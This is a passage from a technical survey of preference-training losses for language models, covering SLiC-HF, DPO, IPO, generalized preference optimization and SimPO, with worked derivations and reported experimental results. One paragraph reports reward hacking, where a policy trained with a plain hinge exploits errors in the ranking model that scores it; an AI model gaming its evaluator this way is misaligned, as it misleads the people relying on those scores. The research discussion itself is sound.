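| Rank | max(0, γ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) | 4.27% |
| Margin | the same, with γ multiplied by s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) | 3.63% |
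| List-wise rank | the same for all pairs, with γ multiplied by the difference in rank | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | minus the average similarity, weighted by probability | 3.47% |

The simplest hinge, with the same margin for every pair, did best, but its lead was small and inconsistent. It had the highest ROUGE-1 score on three datasets and the lowest on the fourth. Zhao and colleagues inferred that the order of the candidates matters more than their similarity to the reference. This is some evidence against scaling margins by how serious a mistake is, as in route planning, although similarity to a single reference is a rough measure of seriousness.

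To keep the model from drifting, sequence likelihood calibration added either cross-entropy on the reference or a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The two worked about equally well, and without either, roughly 85% of the gain remained. Calibration also removed the need to correct for length during generation. Without that correction, the fine-tuned model's score dropped by 5.15%, while the calibrated model's hardly changed.

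### The loss with human preferences

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a reference with human judgements from OpenAI's summarization study. Their loss for a prompt x is

max(0, γ − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − λ log P(y* | x),

where y⁺ is now the response that people preferred. The score difference is u = log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x), and they set γ to 1. After the hinge comes the cross-entropy on a target text y*, with weight λ. The target is either the human-written reference or the best of the model's own candidates. This term keeps the model close to its starting point without a second copy in memory.

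Suppose the preferred summary has a log-probability of −30 and the other −28. Then u is −2 and the hinge loss is 3. Its gradient is −1 with respect to log P(y⁺) and +1 with respect to log P(y⁻), so the loss gives equal weight to raising the preferred summary's log-probability and lowering the other's. The model can also reduce the hinge loss by making both summaries less likely, as long as the other one's log-probability falls faster. The cross-entropy term counters this by raising the probability of the target text. If u is 2 instead, the hinge loss and its gradient are zero, and only the cross-entropy term trains the model.

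Suppose two annotators disagree about summaries A and B, and let u be the log-probability of A minus that of B. When u is between −1 and 1, the gradients from their votes cancel and the pair has no effect. At u = 5, the vote for A contributes no gradient because its margin is met, while the vote for B lowers u at full strength until u reaches 1. If nine annotators prefer A and one prefers B, the single vote still lowers u to 1, but with a tenth of the total weight. A single dissenting or mistaken vote can therefore shrink a large difference in probability that everyone else agrees with, although it cannot reverse the order.

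### Training on human pairs or on the model's own

Zhao and colleagues tested two ways of using the human comparisons. The direct variant trains on the comparisons themselves, which are 64,000 pairs of summaries that other models had written for Reddit posts. The sample-and-rank variant uses the comparisons to train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The fine-tuned model then writes eight summaries of each post, the ranking model compares them in a knock-out tournament, and the seven matches become training pairs.

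The ranking model agreed with 73.23% of held-out human judgements. A reward model of the same size, which scored each summary separately, agreed with 71.34%. Either model can average out random errors by learning from many similar pairs, but any bias it learns affects all the new labels.

The policy had 770 million parameters. The win rate below is the share of posts for which the ranking model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written reference. The references averaged 27 words.

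| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned baseline | 23.57 | 44.96% |
| More fine-tuning, on the summaries people preferred | 31.22 | 51.65% |
| More fine-tuning, on the best of eight own summaries | 28.26 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.03 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank with the reward model | 38.44 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank with the ranking model | 37.96 | 86.21% |

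More fine-tuning on good summaries helped far less than SLiC-HF, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the comparison with a worse summary. But the ranking model used to measure the win rates also labelled the pairs for the best run and chose the checkpoint for the direct run, so a policy could score well by learning that model's biases.

Human judges confirmed the improvement. For 100 posts, three crowd workers each compared four summaries in random order and picked the best. SLiC-HF with the ranking model was chosen 73% of the time, the reference 13%, and the baseline and the further fine-tuned model 5% each. Its average quality rating was 3.82 out of 5, compared with 3.32 for the further fine-tuned model and 3.17 for the reference. It also did best among summaries of similar length.

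The comparison with reinforcement learning was closer. OpenAI had trained a 6-billion-parameter summarization model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and Zhao and colleagues had people compare its summaries with those from SLiC-HF. People preferred SLiC-HF 66% of the time when it used the ranking model and 56% when it used the reward model, but only the first result was statistically significant. The SLiC-HF summaries were also longer, at 36.9 and 38.4 words compared with 33.0, and among summaries of similar length the two methods had similar win rates. SLiC-HF also used a larger model to judge its summaries, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the loss. Its practical advantage was lower memory use, because PPO keeps three additional models in memory during training and SLiC-HF needs only the policy.

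### Why the summaries kept getting longer

In the direct variant, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 41-word figure in the table comes from the checkpoint with the highest win rate, when the growth was still moderate. Zhao and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the summaries grew because other models had written the human preference pairs, which differed from what the policy would write.

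The form of the loss suggests a more specific explanation. The log-probability of a text is a sum with one negative term per token, so longer texts usually have lower log-probabilities. If every token has a probability of 50%, a 24-token summary has a log-probability of −16.6 and a 40-token summary has one of −27.7. When annotators prefer the short summary, u is 11.1, the margin is already met, and the comparison has no effect on training. When they prefer the long one, u is −11.1 and the pair contributes its full gradient. The model therefore learns from comparisons that favour long summaries but not from many of those that favour short ones.

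Random label flips do not remove this imbalance. Flipping a comparison that favoured the short summary adds a pair that pushes the model towards longer text, while flipping one that favoured the long summary removes such a pair. The two effects cancel if annotators prefer short and long summaries equally often. Flips increase the pressure towards longer text only if annotators prefer short summaries more often.

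In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) measured how strongly raw probabilities favour short texts. They simulated an annotator whose preferences followed the probabilities of a small language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. The annotator still preferred a sentence of at most 20 tokens 97% of the time when the alternative had at least 30. When they divided each log-probability by the sentence's length, the figure fell to 5%.

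The human comparisons also favoured longer summaries, since fine-tuning on the preferred ones alone raised the average length from 24 to 31 words. The sample-and-rank variant has the same imbalance in its loss, and its summaries grew to about 38 words before their length stabilised. Its training pairs probably limited this growth, because both summaries in each pair come from the original fine-tuned model, which seldom writes very long ones.

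### Subtracting the reference model

Length is one reason why a fixed margin on raw log-probabilities is a poor target. More generally, u mixes what people prefer with what the model found likely before it saw any comparisons. Rearranging the formula behind DPO separates the two:

log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = log P₀(y⁺) − log P₀(y⁻) + (r⁺ − r⁻) / β,

where P₀ is the reference model and r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards. Only the last term depends on preferences. Suppose two pairs have equally strong preferences, but the reference model's difference is +10 for one and −10 for the other. SLiC-HF leaves the first pair alone and demands a change of 11 in the second.

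Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, corrected this by applying the hinge to the log-ratio difference h, as DPO does with the logistic loss. Every pair then starts at h = 0, regardless of text length, and needs the same change in h to reach the margin. A pair with evenly divided votes stays at zero, so the model keeps its original preference. Liu and colleagues described the resulting loss as the support vector machine counterpart of DPO. Tang and colleagues later placed it in a common family with the logistic and squared losses.

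Their normalised hinge is max(0, 1 − 0.05h), which is 0.05 times a hinge with a margin of 20 on h. To reach that margin, training must multiply the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities by about 485 million. If each summary has 40 tokens, this is an average change of only 0.25 in the log-probability of each token. They also tried factors of 0.005 and 0.5, equivalent to margins of 200 and 2, but 0.05 gave the best win rate on the Reddit summaries.

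They compared the two hinges and the logistic loss on these summaries (TL;DR) and on the helpfulness dialogues in HH-RLHF. The plain hinge here differed slightly from SLiC-HF. Its margin was also 20 rather than 1, and it had no cross-entropy term, because varying that term's weight from 0 to 500 had made almost no difference. RePO, a later hinge method, also omits this term.

The training pairs came from three sources: the human comparisons, the fine-tuned model's responses, and responses selected by rejection sampling optimization (RSO). RSO samples 64 responses from the fine-tuned model and goes through them until it has accepted eight. It accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r is the response's reward and r_max is the highest reward among the remaining responses. The accepted responses approximate those of the best policy for the reward. A ranking model labelled the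 pairs from the last two sources.

The table shows win rates against the fine-tuning targets, as judged by that ranking model and by PaLM 2-L, a large language model not used in the training. DPO refers to the logistic loss with human pairs.

| Pairs | Loss | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2-L | HH-RLHF, ranking model | HH-RLHF, PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Logistic (DPO) | 84.35% | 67.72% | 51.63% | 24.01% |
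| Human | Plain hinge | 86.92% | 60.54% | 35.95% | 15.69% |
| Human | Normalised hinge | 83.93% | 66.63% | 49.55% | 22.89% |
| Fine-tuned model | Logistic | 88.63% | 69.02% | 85.09% | 39.56% |
| Fine-tuned model | Plain hinge | 90.15% | 67.34% | 80.82% | 30.66% |
| Fine-tuned model | Normalised hinge | 88.04% | 68.46% | 82.40% | 35.96% |
| RSO | Logistic | 92.37% | 71.86% | 86.94% | 40.98% |
| RSO | Plain hinge | 93.36% | 69.26% | 82.21% | 32.56% |
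| RSO | Normalised hinge | 92.80% | 70.84% | 84.44% | 38.58% |

Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities raised the scores from PaLM 2-L in all six comparisons between the two hinges, by 1.1 to 7.2 points. On TL;DR, the plain hinge had the highest scores from the ranking model and the lowest from PaLM 2-L for every source of pairs. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the model that scores it.

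The normalised hinge and the logistic loss were much closer. The logistic loss led by 0.6 to 3.6 points in the PaLM 2-L evaluation, but each loss did better in three of the six comparisons when a separately trained reward model was used. One plausible reason is that the factor of 0.05 makes both losses nearly linear over the range where most training may take place. At h = 20, where the hinge reaches its margin, the logistic gradient has fallen only to about half its initial size.

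On HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs mattered more than the loss. Replacing human pairs with RSO pairs raised the PaLM 2-L win rate by about 17 points for the logistic loss and 16 for the normalised hinge, while changing the loss never changed it by more than 9 points. Liu and colleagues also asked people to judge the responses, but each judge compared sources of pairs under a single loss. With RSO pairs, the logistic loss had the higher average quality on TL;DR (4.02 against 3.97 out of 5) and the normalised hinge had the higher average on HH-RLHF (3.60 against 3.37). None of these runs varied the amount of label noise. Only the policies in the first three rows were trained directly on human labels, and among these the logistic loss led the normalised hinge by 1.1 points on both tasks.

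### What distribution the loss recovers

RSO treats preference training as estimating a probability distribution over responses. Dumoulin and colleagues examined when this works. They assumed an annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response's strength is its probability under an implicit distribution p. In their synthetic test, the responses were numbers from −10 to 10, and p had peaks at −2.5 and 2.5. A simulated annotator judged 32,768 random pairs, and a small network trained with the logistic loss reproduced both peaks. They also proved that if the scores are a language model's log-probabilities, the logistic loss is smallest when the model's distribution equals p.

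The hinge in the direct variant of SLiC-HF also works on log-probabilities, but it has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of three responses with majorities of 55%, 60% and 64.7%, the implicit distribution is 42% for A, 35% for B and 23% for C. Without the cross-entropy term, the hinge loss with γ = 1 is smallest when A and B each have 42% and C has 16%. With γ = 5, C falls to 0.3% and A and B split the rest equally. C's probability under the policy therefore depends on the chosen margin as well as on the annotators.

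The logistic loss fails too when annotators have different tastes. In another simulation, one annotator liked iced coffee and another liked hot coffee, and the data did not record who had made each comparison. The fitted model's output was lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted. Similarly, when small language models were trained on comparisons from one simulated annotator who preferred short sentences and another who preferred long ones, they often wrote sentences of medium length.

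A hinge loss does not solve this problem. Suppose 60% of comparisons come from the person who likes hot coffee and 40% from the one who likes it iced, and each prefers lukewarm coffee to the other's favourite. With only these three options, a policy trained with the logistic loss would serve lukewarm coffee 33% of the time. The hinge loss with γ = 1 is lowest when hot coffee scores 1 above iced coffee, but lukewarm coffee can score anything between the two without changing the loss, so the policy could serve it from 21% to 42% of the time.

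## Identity preference optimization and the shared family of losses, 2023 to 2026

DPO rests on a probability model of the annotators, and the hinge losses of sequence likelihood calibration come from support vector machines. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead starts from the question of what a policy trained on preferences should maximise, and arrives at a squared loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in October 2023 in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, where they argued that DPO places too much value on preferences that look nearly certain.

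### Why near-certain preferences are a problem for DPO

Azar and colleagues begin with a general objective. The policy writes a response, and an opponent comes from a fixed pool of other responses to the same prompt. If η is the probability that people prefer the policy's response, the policy should

maximise the average of Ψ(η), minus τ · KL(π, π₀).

Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model π₀, and its weight τ plays the role of β in DPO. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model both correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(η) = log(η / (1 − η)).

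The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising η from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to them, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. At 100% they are infinite, which disables the penalty. The best policy for any Ψ is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(g(y) / τ),

where g(y) is the average of Ψ for response y against the pool. If people always prefer A to B, the gap between g(A) and g(B) is infinite, and dividing it by τ leaves it infinite. B then gets probability zero however large τ is and however much the reference model favoured B.

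Small samples of votes are often unanimous even when people disagree overall. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B and the dataset contains three independent votes on the pair. A wins all three with probability 0.7³, or 34%, and the gap between A and B that minimizes DPO's loss is then infinite. B wins all three with probability 3%, which makes the gap infinite in the wrong direction. With a single vote per pair, as is usual, the gap is always infinite in one direction or the other.

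Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF overfits less than DPO. Infinite scores would minimise the reward model's loss too, but in practice developers regularise the model and it underfits, so its scores stay finite and the penalty in the second stage still works. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though stopping training early can partly make up for it.

### From the identity objective to a squared loss

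IPO sets Ψ(η) = η, the identity function. The value of a response is now its win rate w(y), the average probability that people prefer it to an opponent from the pool. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has something finite to balance. Taking the logarithm of the best policy for two responses y and y′ and subtracting gives

h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ,

where h is the log-ratio difference. It can never exceed 1/τ.

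A developer could estimate the win rates with a reward model, but Azar and colleagues wanted to train directly on comparisons, as DPO does. The first of the three steps in their derivation turns the equation into a loss. A policy that satisfies the equation for every pair also minimises the average of (h − (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ)².

The second step replaces the unknown win rates with recorded votes. Let I be 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y′. The average of (h − I/τ)² differs from the previous loss only by a constant, so the same policy minimises both. This holds even though the targets differ for individual pairs. If annotators prefer y 70% of the time, the average of I is 0.7, which is generally not the difference between the two win rates. But h = a(y) − a(y′), where a is the log-ratio of policy to reference. If y and y′ are independent draws from the same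 pool, the average win rate is one half, and the averages of h · I and h · (w(y) − w(y′)) both equal the average of (2w(y) − 1) · a(y).

The last step counts each comparison in both orders. Seen from the preferred response, I is 1 and the target for h is 1/τ. Seen from the other response, I is 0 and the target is zero. Averaging the two terms gives

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The final term is a constant, which leaves

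IPO loss = (h − 1/(2τ))².

Identity preference optimization uses the squared loss with the margin γ = 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.1, the target is 5, so training aims to multiply the odds of the preferred response against the other by e⁵, about 148. A larger τ ties the model more closely to the reference model and makes the target smaller.

The second step depends on how developers choose their pairs. If they compare some responses only with weak ones, the loss no longer matches the identity objective. This is why the squared loss ranked the wrong response first in the earlier example, where annotators compared only three pairs among four responses.

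### Divided votes and wrong labels

For a pair on which a share η of votes favours A, the average IPO loss is smallest at

h = (2η − 1) / (2τ).

The table applies this to the three votes on the 70% pair. Its entries are h multiplied by β or τ, so they hold for any penalty weight.

| Votes for A and B | Probability | Best βh, DPO | Best τh, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 34.3% | infinite | 0.50 |
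| 2 and 1 | 44.1% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | 18.9% | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| 0 and 3 | 2.7% | minus infinity | −0.50 |
| Unlimited votes, 70% for A | | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The probability-weighted average of the four IPO values is exactly 0.20, the value for unlimited votes. Because the IPO formula is linear in the vote share, errors from small samples cancel across many similar pairs. The DPO values have no finite average.

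*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which uses a reward model to adapt DPO to each pair, criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target. IPO's target of 0.5 exaggerates the difference for pairs that Bradley-Terry scores would put closer together and shrinks it for pairs they would put further apart. This criticism is correct when each pair has a single label or a majority verdict and the model treats every pair separately. When the data contain all the votes, or the network pools similar pairs, the best τh for a pair with a 55% preference is 0.05, compared with 0.20 under Bradley-Terry, so IPO understates weak preferences as well as strong ones.

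IPO bounds the value of a preference and the target, but its squared loss is unbounded and gives a label that the model confidently contradicts a larger gradient than the hinge does. With τ = 0.1, a mislabelled pair at h = −5 has twice the gradient it had at the start of training, while a hinge with the same target has the same gradient at both points.

The target limits the pull of a wrong label to three times its initial size at the optimum of the identity objective, because no h there exceeds 1/τ, twice the target. A network may exceed that range during training. Randomly flipping labels at rate ε multiplies every optimal h by 1 − 2ε, and later work on mislabelled preferences corrects for this uniform scaling.

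### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with two to four possible responses and no prompt, known as bandits. In the simplest, there are two responses, people always prefer the first, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. DPO's optimum gives the first response 100% for every τ. IPO's optimum gives it σ(1/(2τ)), which is 99% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10.

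In the next test, the policy learned from three recorded comparisons: A over B, B over C, and A over C. Azar and colleagues trained three adjustable scores for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per run. DPO always converged to A alone, while IPO still gave all three responses meaningful probability when τ was large. Minimizing the IPO loss on these data gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% for τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% for τ = 0.1.

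They also report that DPO drives a response that never wins a comparison to probability zero at every τ, while IPO lowers its probability by an amount that depends on τ. This result matters more in practice because large datasets contain many responses that appear once and lose. However, the data they print for this test are two opposite votes on A and B, and neither loss would change the score of C without a comparison that includes it. The reported result does follow if C also loses once to B. The probability of C that minimizes the loss is then zero for DPO, and for IPO it is 23% at τ = 1 and 0.3% at τ = 0.1.

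A final test used four responses with partly circular preferences. The fourth response beat each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beat the second 99% of the time and lost to the rest. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the extreme 99% preference, but this explanation is incomplete. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the logistic loss ranks responses by how often they win, and the fourth response has a win rate of 69% against 50% for the first. DPO's result must therefore have depended on something else in the set-up, such as uneven sampling.

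Azar and colleagues ran none of these experiments on a language model and left that to future work. The experiments do confirm the argument that, when the data are unanimous, τ controls the result under IPO but not under DPO.

That control covers only the responses in the comparisons. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says the squared loss keeps log-ratio differences close to those of the reference model, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this does not keep the policy itself close. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, annotators compare only the first two and always prefer the first, and the target is h = 1. Probabilities of 73%, 27% and 0% reach the target exactly, but so do 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this and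 prove that the solution is unique only if the comparisons cover every response the reference model can produce, which no dataset of text does. DPO and a hinge on h have the same limitation.

### When zero loss leaves a pair misranked

A finite target can leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Let c be the log-probability that the reference model gives the rejected response minus the one it gives the preferred response. The trained policy is more likely to write the preferred response only if h exceeds c. The IPO loss is zero at h = 1/(2τ), so if c is larger than that, the loss can be zero while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response.

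Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −40 for the preferred response and −28 for the rejected one, so c is 12. With τ = 0.1, IPO reaches zero loss at h = 5, where the preferred response is still about 1,100 (e⁷) times less likely than the rejected one. Ranking the pair correctly would raise the loss to at least 49.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, analysed this problem mainly for DPO and proved an analogous result for IPO. Under DPO, a pair is in the right order exactly when its loss is at most −log σ(βc). In the example with β = 0.1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.26. DPO has no finite target, so longer training could in principle lower the loss that far, but it seldom did in their experiments. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. In the Pythia run they describe, fewer than 10% of the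 initially misranked training pairs had changed order when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from pairs that were already in the right order.

Four released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, show the same pattern. On one validation set, they gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised the share to 53% or 54%.

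How much this matters depends on where c comes from. Preferred responses are usually longer, and longer texts have lower probabilities, so much of the misranking may be due to length rather than content. The rise after dividing by length supports this, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to correct were substantially longer. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their DPO runs, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

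The plain hinge of SLiC-HF avoids the problem in principle, because it compares raw log-probabilities and keeps pushing until the preferred response is more likely by γ. Its drawback is the bias towards long responses in the comparisons that remain active. A loss on h starts every pair from the same point but takes the reference model's odds as given. This is intended in the identity objective, where the penalty is meant to preserve those odds unless preferences outweigh them. It also helps when labels are noisy. If the label in the example is wrong, IPO leaves in place a correct ranking that the plain hinge would try to reverse.

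### One convex function per method

Tang and colleagues wrote DPO, SLiC and IPO as cases of a single method, generalized preference optimization (GPO), which minimises the average of f(βh) for some function f. The logistic loss gives DPO, the hinge loss gives SLiC without its cross-entropy term, and the squared loss gives IPO with β equal to 2τ. Any other classification loss gives a new method. They tried the exponential loss from AdaBoost, the truncated squared loss (the squared hinge), and the Savage loss, which is known for tolerating outliers. The Savage loss flattens out for badly misranked pairs, so it is not convex, although they list it as convex.

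Near h = 0, where training starts, any smooth f resembles a parabola. Its slope favours the preferred response, and its curvature penalises large values of h², which keeps the policy near the reference model. The ratio of curvature to slope measures the strength of this hold relative to IPO at the same β. The ratio is one half for the logistic loss, so DPO with β = 2 initially behaves like the squared loss with β = 1. The approximation does not apply to the hinge, which has no curvature at zero.

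Further out, the tail of f matters more, meaning its shape for large positive u.

| Loss | f(u), with u = βh | Curvature relative to slope at u = 0 | Effect on a correctly ranked pair at large u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 1/2 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | 1 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + exp(u))² | 1/2 | Pushes up, ever more weakly |
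| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 0 | None |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − u)² | 1 | None |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 1 | Pushes down |

Tang and colleagues repeated the bandit test with three ordered responses at β = 1. The first three losses in the table converged to the top response alone, and the last three did not. IPO's advantage on unanimous data therefore comes from its finite target, which the hinge loss also has.

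They also compared the regularisation toward the reference model in these losses with the KL penalty it is supposed to replace. The curvature term penalises h² on the responses in the dataset. Its gradient has the same form as that of the KL divergence, but the latter averages over responses generated by the policy. The two penalties can diverge once the policy generates text unlike the data. In a summarisation experiment with the squared loss, they rose together while the policy stayed near the reference model, the dataset penalty from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 30. With weak regularisation, they tracked each other less closely.

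### Similar results once β is tuned

Tang and colleagues tested how much these differences matter on a summarisation dataset relabelled by an 11-billion-parameter preference model. They trained smaller policies with all six losses and a wide range of β, and used the same preference model to evaluate them every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps. For every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The curves of win rate against KL divergence nearly coincided and peaked at about the same divergence.

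The squared and truncated squared losses performed best at a β of about 1, while most of the others performed best at about 10. At large β, the policy stayed closest to the reference model under the two squared losses, moved further under the hinge, and moved furthest under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses. The exponential loss has the same relative curvature at zero as the squared loss but behaved like the logistic loss, so a loss's tail seems to predict how far the policy will drift better than its curvature at zero does.

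A second experiment used the original human labels for training and PaLM 2 to compare 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their best results were similar. When the policies trained with β = 0.1 were compared directly with each other, none was clearly better than the others.

This agrees with the small gaps between the logistic loss and the normalised hinge in the earlier rejection sampling experiments. It also means that comparing two losses at the same β is not very informative, because each may need a different β. There is less evidence about noise, because the relabelled data came from a single model with consistent preferences, and Tang and colleagues did not vary the level of noise in the human labels. A loss that matches the others on this dataset could still do worse on one with more labelling errors.

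### Over-optimisation with finite targets

Tang and colleagues found that too much training hurts under every loss. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied this decline in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and tried six values of the main hyperparameter for each loss. One training set was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 comparisons, and the other had over 100,000. A reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with answers from other language models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

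A larger gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses did not reliably improve the answers. The runs with the largest gaps often did worse, and under DPO and IPO, very large gaps came with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 steps. Making the preferred responses more likely did not reliably help either. For both model sizes, a curve that rises and then falls fit the relation between that likelihood and the win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line.

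The decline under IPO shows that a finite target does not prevent over-optimisation. One reason is that the target can be large, with h = 50 when τ = 0.01. Another is that the target applies only to pairs in the dataset, while the decline occurs in new answers. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's next-token probabilities instead. As the preferred responses become less likely, probability first spreads more evenly over the ten most likely tokens, which increases diversity and can improve quality. When probability starts to concentrate again, or when the top ten tokens together lose probability, quality is about to fall.

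Their comparison is weaker evidence about the hinge itself, because the three methods differed in normalisation and regularisation as well as in the shape of the loss. The hinge method used the average log-probability per token, with γ = 1 and no reference model, and added a separate term to keep the preferred response likely. DPO and IPO used total log-probabilities. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a margin of 1 per token is a difference of 100 in the total.

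### How IPO depends on the choice of opponents

IPO scores a response by its win rate, which depends on the responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences of this dependence. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to a poor response C 99% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that they prefer A to C 99.6% of the time. If 90% of the sampled responses are C, the win rates of A and B differ by only 2.5 percentage points, because both nearly always win. If 10% are C, they differ by 18 points. With the same preferences and τ = 0.1, the best h between A and B is therefore 0.25 in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

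When Bradley-Terry holds, the logistic loss would give the same gap in both cases, because the log-odds between A and B do not depend on C. IPO's main theoretical attraction is that it does not rely on that model, but this sensitivity is a drawback. Chen, He and colleagues prove that sampling more from the better responses widens IPO's gaps under fairly general conditions. They report a similar effect for DPO, but it can arise only when preferences depart from Bradley-Terry.

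In this example, the order of A and B stays correct. Chen, He and colleagues prove that IPO ranks responses correctly under any sampling if preferences are strongly transitive. This means that when A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B, and at least as often as they prefer B to C. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition. Without it, no fixed sampling method guarantees that a response that beats every other by majority vote will rank first.

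For example, let A beat both B and C with 51% of the votes, while B beats C with 99%. If all three are sampled equally often, B has a win rate of 66% and A has 51%, so IPO ranks B first. The logistic loss does too, and a hinge loss with a fixed margin ties them. IPO puts A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses. Chen, He and colleagues prove that when one response beats all others, a suitable sampling distribution always exists and generally favours the better responses, but finding it requires an estimate of the preferences. A's majorities are also so narrow that an error that flips 2% of the votes for A and none of the votes against it would reverse both, although random flips that affect all votes equally would only shrink them.

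### Targets that accumulate over rounds

Many developers now train in rounds, sampling new responses from the latest policy and collecting preferences on them. They sometimes also replace the reference model with the latest policy. The 2024 work on online preference optimisation introduced online IPO, a version of IPO for this setting. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), online IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that looks for a policy to which people prefer no alternative.

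Replacing the reference model between rounds removes the bound on h, because each round's target is relative to the current reference and the changes add up. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, τ is 0.1, and the first policy gives each response 50%. One round of IPO raises A to 52.5%. With a fixed reference model, A stays there in later rounds. If each round's policy becomes the next reference, h grows by 0.1 per round, and after 50 rounds A's probability is 99.3%. The same happens if people are otherwise evenly divided and a shared bias, such as a taste for longer answers, adds the extra percentage point.

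Chen, He and colleagues prove that this collapse occurs for strongly transitive preferences in general. Even when the reference only partly follows the policy, the policy can come arbitrarily close to always giving a single response if τ is small and most samples come from the current policy.

Circular preferences cause a different failure. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70% to 30%. An even mix of the three is a stable compromise in principle. But if the reference model is fixed and uniform and all samples come from the current policy, the policy's probabilities circle around that mix without settling when τ is below about 0.12, and are certain to converge only when τ is above about 0.17. If the reference model always follows the policy, no value of τ prevents the circling. Keeping part of the samples and the reference model fixed makes both failures less likely.

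To see how common this might be, they built preference tables from the human ratings in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Each table covered four responses to one prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked a rated quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability. Of the resulting tables, 4,924 were strongly transitive and 118 had cycles. Across 3,000 simulated rounds, a smaller τ, more samples from the current policy, or a reference model that followed the policy more closely increased the average concentration on one response and the average size of the oscillations. The simulations updated the probabilities directly from these tables, so they left out neural network errors. Picking the quality at random for each pair may also produce more cycles than real annotators would.

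## Target margins in direct policy training, 2024 to 2026

IPO sets its target on the log-ratio difference, so the odds it targets for the policy depend on the reference model's odds. From 2024, several methods applied a margin directly to the policy's probabilities or chose a different margin for each pair. In 2026, a theoretical paper claimed that preference training cannot be reliable without a margin.

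### SimPO: a fixed margin without a reference model

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO scores a response by how far the policy has moved from the reference model, while the trained policy generates text from its own probabilities. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

SimPO uses that average as the score. Let ℓ be the average for the preferred response minus the average for the other:

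ℓ = log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. The score difference is u = βℓ. As in the Llama 2 reward models, a margin is subtracted inside the logistic loss, but SimPO uses the same γ for every pair instead of one that depends on the annotator's rating:

SimPO loss = −log σ(βℓ − γ).

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length offsets the advantage that raw log-probabilities give to short texts. When Meng and colleagues left out this division, the policy moved towards longer and worse responses.

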